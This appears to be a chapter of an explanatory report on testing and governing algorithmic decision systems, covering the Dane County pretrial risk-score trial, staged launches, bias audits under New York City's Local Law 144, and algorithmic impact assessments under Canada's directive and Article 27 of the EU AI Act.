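The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the score's errors. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25 percent. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did.

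Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. The score changed some decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45 percent received a signature bond when the official saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. But there was no significant difference in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The rate of new crime was 28 percent with the score and 27 percent without it.

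Griffin and colleagues conclude that the score had no effect on these outcomes, which slightly overstates the evidence. In the interim data, for example, the 95 percent interval for the change in new crime runs from about −5 to 3 points. A larger sample narrows such a range but cannot rule out a small effect.

### Why a score's accuracy and its effect differ

A score can change an outcome only if the decision-maker responds to it in the right cases and the decision affects what the person does next. In the interim data, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when they saw it and 69.9 percent when they did not. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not under bail. If the 5.6-point change in agreement were unrelated to who was in that group, it could affect about 3 outcomes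 in 1,000. Griffin and colleagues also found that the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly. They offer both explanations as their best guess.

A second trial of the same instrument, in Utah, shows that its effect also depends on the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from there. Unlike in Wisconsin, the judges were harsher than the PSA. They released people without cash bail in 23.6 percent of cases when they saw the PSA, compared with 18.3 percent when they did not.

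Whether that was an improvement depends partly on how harmful one considers bail. The greater the assumed harm, the more the Utah data favour giving judges the PSA. Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores for predicting only what happens without an intervention. An accurate risk score would not distinguish between three defendants who are equally likely to offend if released, even though bail might deter one, make no difference to another, and lead the third to commit a crime because of the lost money or liberty.

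The Utah conclusions rely on the assumption that the researchers saw everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The simple comparison in Wisconsin does not need this assumption. It is plausible in Utah because judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files.

Trials of other systems have found benefits. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial in which advisers at Georgia State University used student data to decide whom to help, and graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points. But such evidence is scarce. Of 1,357 AI medical devices that American regulators had authorised by December 2025, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

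An organisation that runs a trial may adopt the tool before it has the final results. Dane County began giving judges the PSA in every eligible case in January 2020, as announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), four years before the final results arrived.

### Staged launches

A staged launch widens a system's use or reduces human supervision in steps. For example, a health service might let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of creams and gels. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

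The short list limits how much damage a mistake can do, and the early approvals let a doctor stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. But even if no serious error occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence, which is 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. If one patient in 10,000 had a severe reaction, the chance of seeing any case among the first 500 would be only about 5 percent.

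Reaching a set number of patients is also a weak reason to loosen supervision unless the results so far are good. The invented city could add a stopping rule to its pilot. Suppose the pilot covers 1,000 applications, 200 of them from group B. If the system performs as it did in testing, it should wrongly flag about 16 of the 200. The city could pause the pilot as soon as it finds 25 wrong flags in group B. That would happen only about 2 percent of the time if the true rate were the same as in testing, but about 93 percent of the time if it were double. Investigators would have to finish cases quickly, because the city learns that a flag was wrong only when an investigation ends.

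### Rare and slow harms

Trials detect common events much sooner than rare ones. Suppose the city randomly assigns each application either to its caseworkers or to the system, and that the earlier estimates of their effects are right. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting each difference, it would need roughly these numbers:

| Outcome | Caseworkers | System | Applications needed | Time needed |
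|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong investigations, everyone | 7.0% | 5.2% | 5,500 | 7 months |
| Wrong investigations, group B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5,100 from group B | 2½ years |
| Households that miss rent | 0.94% | 0.84% | 277,000 | 28 years |

The city would probably confirm the overall benefit about two years before it could confirm the harm to group B. A trial that stops at the first significant result would therefore favour the system. The city could reduce this risk by keeping the trial open until it includes enough cases from group B, or by running it jointly with other cities. The city will probably never measure the effect on missed rent directly, so it would have to combine the number of wrong investigations with separate evidence on what an investigation does to a household.

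Detecting slow harms requires long follow-up as well as many cases. Amsterdam projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, but a pilot of a few months could not have tested either forecast. The Dane County researchers followed people for two years. By the time a trial that long ends, the developer may have replaced the model or the government may have changed the rules.

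### Consent

Patients can usually refuse to join a medical trial, but people who need welfare or have just been arrested have much less choice. The Dane County trial also depended on arrested people not knowing whether the judge had seen the score, because knowing might have changed their behaviour. Harvard's ethics board approved the trial.

Amsterdam consulted representatives of the people affected and then went ahead against their advice. Its Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, according to the Pulitzer Center. A right to appeal may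 not settle such objections, since research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that the prospect of an appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

Testing without individual consent is easiest to justify when the existing practice may be just as harmful. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases too, and applicants had never consented to those. This argument supports comparing the two procedures when nobody knows beforehand which is better, but it gives less support to a pilot that puts every applicant through the new system.

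An agency running a trial could let applicants choose screening by a caseworker instead of by the system. But if people who expect to be wrongly flagged opt out more often, the trial will make the system look safer than it is.

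## Independent bias audits

In most of the tests described so far, an organisation checks a system that it hopes to use. In a bias audit, people who did not build the system check it. The audit is internal if they work for the same organisation, and independent if they are outsiders with no stake in the result.

Suppose the invented city buys its flagging system from a software company and hires an auditor before launch. The auditor needs five things:

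| Need | In the invented city | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A way to submit applications and see the scores, and preferably the model and its training data | The auditor may find a gap between groups but not its cause |
| Data | Past applications with checked outcomes and known group membership | The auditor has to use made-up cases or guess who belongs to which group |
| A defined system | A dated version, its threshold, and a description of what staff do with a flag | The city may launch something the auditor never tested |
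| A standard | A metric and a limit, both fixed before testing | Almost any result can count as a pass |
| Freedom to publish | A contract that lets the auditor release bad results | The public sees only the good ones |

Auditors often work without everything they need. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists obstacles including restricted data, disagreement about who is a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which metric to use. It adds that the law does not always require disclosure of the audit report.

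### What an internal audit can reach

Companies often protect their models and training data as trade secrets, so outside auditors may only be able to submit inputs and look at the outputs. That is enough for a paired test, but it does not reveal which outcome the developers chose to predict or which alternatives they rejected. Internal auditors can read the design documents, question the engineers and recommend dropping the project before anyone is harmed. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for internal audits.

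| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for, whom it could affect and which principles it has to meet | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify the people involved, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the developers have described the data and the model, and fill any gaps | Checklist, data and model descriptions |
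| Testing | Try inputs chosen to make the system fail, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise whether to launch, change or drop the system | Repair plan, record of design decisions, summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from aerospace engineering, where designers work through the ways a part could fail before they build it. Raji and colleagues apply it to two invented products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The booth would fail more often for autistic people and for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common, and the company could use more varied training data and leave the feature off unless the customer switches it on. The second is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false positive could break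 up a family and a false negative could leave a child in danger. The auditors might advise cancelling the project in this case.

Because both products are invented, they illustrate the procedure but do not show that it catches harms developers would otherwise miss. Raji and colleagues also do not specify how close to equal a system's error rates must be. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

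### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer or employment agency that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions must have had the tool audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explained these duties to auditors in its *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

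The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the score no more weight than the interview therefore does not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does.

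The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

For tools that score candidates without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates.

Comparing how often each group scores above the median can hide a large disparity, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 1, but if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at one-ninth of the men's rate. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) compared the measure with alternatives on theoretical examples and concluded that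 it cannot reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors do not have to examine age or disability, and they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Employers do not have to offer candidates a human alternative unless another law requires it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Auditors can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, sets criteria that also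 cover how an employer controls the risk of disparities and decides which harms to reduce first.

### Pooling data from several employers

An employer that has never used a tool has no records of its own to audit. The rules let it rely on other employers' records, so an audit before its own launch may depend on people whom the tool has already affected elsewhere. Employers that already use the same tool can also pool their data. In the example below, two employers do so:

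| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Employer 2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 140 of 500 (28%) | 214 of 500 (42.8%) | 1.53 |

Both employers select women at a lower rate than men, but women have the higher selection rate when the figures are pooled. Under the law's formula, the pooled impact ratio would be 1 for women and 0.65 for men. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because 80 percent of the women applied to Employer 1, which selects about half of its applicants, while 80 percent of the men applied to Employer 2, which selects fewer than a fifth. Employer 2 could publish the pooled audit and appear to favour women.

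An auditor can correct for the different mix of applicants by giving each employer equal weight. The average selection rates are then 40 percent for men and 32 percent for women, a ratio of 0.80. This correctly shows that women are selected at a lower rate, but it still hides Employer 2's ratio of 0.70, so applicants need separate figures for each employer. Pooling different jobs at a single employer can mislead in the same way.

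In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its published audit. Four companies' audits of tools from HireVue, a recruitment software firm, seemed to repeat the same underlying results, possibly because the companies' data had been pooled.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

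The researchers could not say how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use an algorithmic hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most of the employers in the sample had recruited Cornell University graduates, so the results may not represent shops, warehouses or other workplaces that hire few graduates.

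Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Auditors described worse results in Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. As Wright and colleagues report, the auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below the threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A lawyer might advise an employer not to publish, because one violation can cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that uses the audit as evidence could cost much more. The interviews do not show how often employers withhold audits, but selective publication would explain why the published ratios are so much better than those the auditors described.

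Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier count because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53 percent. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where groups are smaller and chance has more effect.

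Some of the audits could not have detected bias. The law allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real records, and 16 percent of the reports did. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not show whether the tool was biased. In 54 percent of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's formula. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

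### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more applicants than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown membership, the group's true selection rate lies between

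s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

These limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that either none or all of them were selected. Suppose Employer 1 also had 100 applicants of unknown sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 percent (200 / 500) to 60 percent (300 / 500). If the men's rate stayed at 60 percent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1, although the audit would report 0.83.

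By this method, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as applicants whose group was known, the figure fell to 28 percent.

### Enforcement

DCWP waits for complaints, but applicants seldom know that software made the decision or whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff rang the city's helpline to ask about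 hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right agency.

These potential breaches of the law's audit requirements show that a regulator can read an inadequate audit and miss its faults, though they do not show that the 17 companies discriminated. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

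### Systems that the vendor controls

Most employers rent their hiring tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's training data. New York can regulate employers in the city but has little power over software companies elsewhere. Colleges have the same problem with early warning systems, which predict which students will fail to complete their courses so that advisers can contact them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, describe what a college typically controls:

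| The college can see or change | Only the vendor can see or change |
|---|---|
| Its own student records | Which inputs the model uses |
| The scores | The outcome the model predicts |
| The threshold for contacting a student | The make-up of the training data |
| What later happened to each student | What the training rewards |

With the items in the left-hand column, a college can calculate flag rates, error rates and calibration for each group, but it cannot train the model to predict a different outcome, the change that most reduced the bias in the hospital software.

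McConvey and colleagues tested six published methods that try to make a system fairer by adjusting its results. They used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to build a stand-in for the vendor's model, which they then treated as a black box. The table compares three of the methods on 42,138 students whose records were not used in training. "Missed" means the share of students who did not complete their programme and were not flagged by the system.

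| Method | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Domestic students missed | International students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Equal flag rates | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

"Reject option" changes the result for borderline students according to their group. "Bias mitigation" uses a substitute model to estimate which students' predictions would change if they belonged to another group. Both widened the gap in flag rates because, as the researchers had implemented them, they treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and predicted success for more of its members. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for more of them, so advisers would have overlooked even more of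 those who needed help. The third method brought the flag rates close together by flagging more than half of all students, far more than advisers could contact.

The researchers then reran the first two methods, treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject option cut the gap in flag rates from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points but missed more domestic students than before, while bias mitigation changed nothing. The failures therefore came partly from how the researchers adapted the methods. The exact figures would differ for a vendor's live model, but a college that buys a "fairness adjustment" would still need to ask which group it favours and check which students it removes from the advisers' lists.

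Clients have the most leverage before they sign a contract. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require the vendor to disclose who was in the training data and how it chose the inputs, allow regular audits, provide remedies if disparities exceed an agreed limit, and give the client a right to retraining. They also cite research finding that audit rights achieved little in practice because the systems were complex and vendors did not cooperate. Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface for running any test they like without seeing the model's parameters, which would protect the vendor's trade secrets.

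### Who chooses the auditor and the data

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the company that makes or uses it. But the audited company may choose the auditor and pay the fee, so it can look for a lenient auditor, a practice known as opinion shopping. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have withheld audits that their tools failed.

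A company can also get a better result from an honest auditor by choosing which data to supply. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a true ratio of 0.75. In a sample of 200 men and 200 women, the measured ratio has about a 32 percent chance of reaching 0.8 by luck. If the company has five such samples from different months and submits the best one, the chance rises to about 85 percent, even though every number in the audit is accurate. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the period, the jobs and the metric before anyone sees the results, or by asking for all the records.

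The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution auditing. Wright and colleagues cite a two-year experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not isolate the effect of payment, and bias is harder to recheck than factory emissions. A city could still copy the design by collecting fees from employers and assigning the auditors itself.

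### The case for narrow audits

Defenders of laws like New York's can reply that even a narrow audit creates a record that other people can check. Rotterdam's residents waited six years for a full public account of the model that scored them, whereas outsiders had 116 audits to examine within about 16 months of Local Law 144 taking effect. They found duplicated results, impossible ratios and randomly generated scores in those audits. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the law, think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

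A poor audit can give false reassurance. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. There is no evidence yet on whether the law has reduced discrimination. An employer that drops its software goes back to human screening, which may be more biased or less, and the law does not require anyone to audit it.

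The reply also depends on the records surviving. Some employers erased each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues could verify their copy of the data. They recommend requiring employers to file an audit in a public register before they start using a tool. For outsiders to check the result, each entry would need to include the tool's version, the employer's actual threshold, the numbers of applicants and people selected in each group, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown.

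## Carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying, rating and reducing a system's effects on people, normally before anyone uses it. It is broader than a bias audit, which usually covers one system and a fixed set of metrics. Impact assessors decide which harms matter, collect the results of any tests and audits, choose safeguards, and advise whether the organisation should use the system.

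### From environmental reviews to algorithms

The procedure comes from environmental law. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to describe a major project's environmental effects, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. This duty is procedural, so an agency that has described the damage properly may still choose the most damaging option. A California law from the same year goes further and generally stops public bodies from approving a harmful project if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially reduce the harm.

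In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, adapted the idea to software. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker proposed that public agencies disclose the systems they use or plan to buy, assess each one, give outside researchers access and invite public comment. People could challenge an assessment they thought inadequate. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws instead on California's approach. It proposes a "human impact statement" in which an organisation commits to avoiding discrimination as well as following a procedure, and explains why it chose one design over others.

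Canada's federal government required its own departments to carry out assessments under a directive that took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

### The steps in order

| Step | In the invented city | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the decision and its alternatives | Choosing 1,240 applications a year to investigate, by system, caseworkers or lottery | Before testing |
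| 2. Identify the people affected | Applicants in both groups, their families, caseworkers | Before testing |
| 3. List possible harms with those people | Late payments, missed rent, abandoned claims, honest applicants treated as suspects | Before testing |
| 4. Gather test results | Error rates by group, a silent trial, an outside audit | During testing |
| 5. Rate likelihood and severity | A panel rates each harm and records its reasons | After testing |
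| 6. Choose safeguards | Changes to the model, to investigations or to payments | After testing, with a retest if the model changes |
| 7. Decide whether to proceed | A senior official who does not run the project signs the decision | Before launch |
| 8. Publish | The assessment, including the options the city rejected | Before launch |
| 9. Set triggers for review | Events that oblige the city to reopen the assessment | Before launch |

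The first three steps come before testing because they determine what to test. If applicants say that the worst part of an investigation is the weeks without money, the city knows to measure how long investigations delay payments. An assessor who starts from the test results is likely to list only the harms the tests measured.

The description in step 1 has to cover what staff do with the output. Robodebt's manual and automated versions used the same formula, but recipients' contact with staff differed greatly between the two, so an assessor who described only the formula would have missed the change.

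It is often unclear who should do this work. For a 2025 report, FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed people who build, use or study AI systems. Many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), one privacy professional worried that assessing rights other than privacy could mean "invading some other team's scope". Other interviewees had already carried out such assessments, in two cases using a published Dutch method.

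### Ways of listing harms

Workshops should draw on what applicants know about how an investigation affects a household, and applicants can question a system's purpose as well as its accuracy. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, called the whole welfare experiment disproportionate, an objection that could not have come from comparing error rates. One of the privacy professionals also valued bringing together people with different perspectives, and thought a method they already used for data protection risks would work for other rights.

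But a workshop is a poor way to find statistical patterns, and it will miss people who are too afraid of the agency to attend. The city could reach some of them through advice centres and tenants' groups, and pay people for their time.

**Incident records.** The AI Incident Database, a public collection made up largely of press reports, records harms that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. Past cases are useful because they often show how the harm came about. The city could use the Dutch and Australian scandals alone to list honest mistakes treated as fraud, letters without a telephone number, and applicants who confirm a figure without knowing how the system will use it. But such records depend on somebody noticing the harm and a reporter covering it. They contain little about people who quietly gave up a claim, or about new uses.

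**Language models.** *AHA!* (Buçinca et al., 2023), short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", presents a tool for drafting lists of harms. The user describes a planned system, and the tool writes a short story for each pairing of a kind of person affected with a kind of faulty behaviour, such as a false positive. Crowd workers and a language model then complete each story by describing the harm that might follow. For the invented city, one story might concern a single parent whom the system wrongly flags in the week before the rent is due.

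The researchers collected 4,113 examples of harm across five planned systems. Crowd workers and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the tool had shown them harms and affected people they would not have thought of. They also warned that it could replace the problem of thinking up harms with that of reviewing a very long list. Newer models could probably write better examples, but that would not shorten the list.

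*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for people building AI applications. It shows them news reports of related failures, taken from incident records, and possible harms generated by a language model. In a study of 42 such people, those who used it became better at identifying harms on their own.

Neither study compared its lists with the harms that a finished system went on to cause. The studies therefore show that these tools help people think of a wider range of harms, but not how many real harms the tools would catch. The professionals who tried AHA! disagreed about whether to use it at the start or as a later check. The later check seems safer for a public agency, because if the city starts by giving applicants a finished list, they may spend the workshop correcting it instead of describing their own experience.

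### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment before they deploy an automated decision system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will manage it. Departments fill it in at the start of the design phase to learn which duties will apply, and again before launch to check that their answers match the system they built.

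Each answer about risk adds points to a "raw impact score". The right-hand column below shows invented scores for the city, assuming it borrows the questionnaire.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | The city's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 88 |

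The score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25 percent, level II from 26 to 50, level III from 51 to 75, and level IV from 76 to 100. The city's 88 points are 52 percent of the maximum, which puts the system at level III, "high impact".

The city then answers the questions about consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, which carry up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80 percent of these, it deducts 15 percent from its raw score. Suppose it earns 62 points, just over 80 percent. Its score falls from 52 to about 44 percent, and the system moves down to level II, "moderate impact". (If the rule means 15 percentage points instead, the score is 37 percent and the level is the same.)

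Even at the lower level, the system could still wrongly flag 520 people a year and cause 84 households to miss the rent. Some of the promised measures may reduce those numbers, but the city gets the deduction without having to show that they do. The deduction is also all or nothing, so with 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the system would have stayed at level III.

The level matters because it determines what the department must do. The main duties that varied by level in 2024, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, were:

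| Level | Human involvement | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III | A person must make the final decision | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV | A person must make the final decision | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

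A department that moved from level III to level II would therefore have avoided the requirements for a human decision and senior approval. Other duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, monitoring of outcomes, and a way for people to challenge decisions. For example, the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning system that sorts work gave it a raw score of 30 under an older version of the questionnaire, which put it at level I, with no peer review.

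The scoring can make a harmful system look less harmful than it is, partly because the questions on impact carry fewer points than those on data. A system that received the worst possible score on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would reach only 31 percent, or level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows how much the total depends on things other than the effect on people.

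Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has never checked whether its system works equally well for disabled applicants can therefore score lower than one that checked and found a problem. Assigning the highest score to unknown answers instead would give departments a reason to find out.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

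Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt. Hiring software is high-risk, but a private company that uses it to screen job applicants does not normally have to carry out this assessment. The invented city would almost certainly have to carry one out if it were in Europe.

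The assessment must contain six things:

- The process in which the organisation will use the system.
- How long and how often it will use the system.
- The kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect.
- The specific risks of harm to them.
- The arrangements for human oversight.
- What the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

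Article 27 does not require the organisation to test the system itself. The organisation must take account of information from the provider, which should cover accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. But the provider may have measured that performance on a different population. Article 27 also does not require a comparison with alternatives, so an assessment could comply without considering caseworkers or a lottery.

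The duty applies to the first use of a system. *Article 27*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows an organisation in similar cases to rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider carried out, and requires it to update the information when something changes. Reusing an assessment saves work when two cities run the same process, but it is risky if they investigate people differently or serve different populations.

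Consulting affected people is optional. Recital 96, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

Organisations covered by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must carry out fundamental rights impact assessments from 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the form they will have to use, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the draft turns the requirements of Article 27 into a series of questions. An accompanying notice covers who must complete the form and when. The Commission is also recruiting organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems and plans an online version of the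 final form. Organisations will submit the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

Standard forms make the duty easier to meet and answers easier to compare. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written by the civil society organisation ECNL with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. Software may make this more tempting. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released a free program that takes users through the assessment and produces a report. The authority cautions that the results depend on what the organisation enters (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

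### Rating each right separately

Article 27 of the AI Act does not set out how to rate a risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for researchers applying for EU funding. The Commission's research department published the note in May 2026 and stated that it is not official EU guidance, though the method is meant to be consistent with the Act.

Assessors rate each right as low, medium, high or very high. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains that the rating combines the probability of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its gravity and the difficulty of repairing it. Assessors do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them. A panel in the invented city might reach these ratings, with the number of people affected counted under likelihood and the difficulty of repair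 under severity:

| Right | Evidence | Likelihood | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The system flags 10% of error-free applicants in group B and 5% in A | Very high | High | Very high |
| Social assistance | 84 households miss the rent, and an unknown number of people stop claiming | Medium | Very high | High |
| Private life | 520 people face a needless investigation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
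| Effective remedy | Applicants can appeal, and most appeals end within a month | Low | Medium | Low |

If the panel coded these ratings from 1 to 4 and averaged them, the result would be 2.5, halfway between medium and high. The city could lower the average by continuing to pay benefits during investigations, even if the system kept flagging group B's honest applicants at twice the rate of group A's. Mantelero (2024) rejects combined scores in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* because each right protects something different, so a small risk to one cannot make up for a large risk to another. He also criticises the thresholds in Canada's questionnaire.

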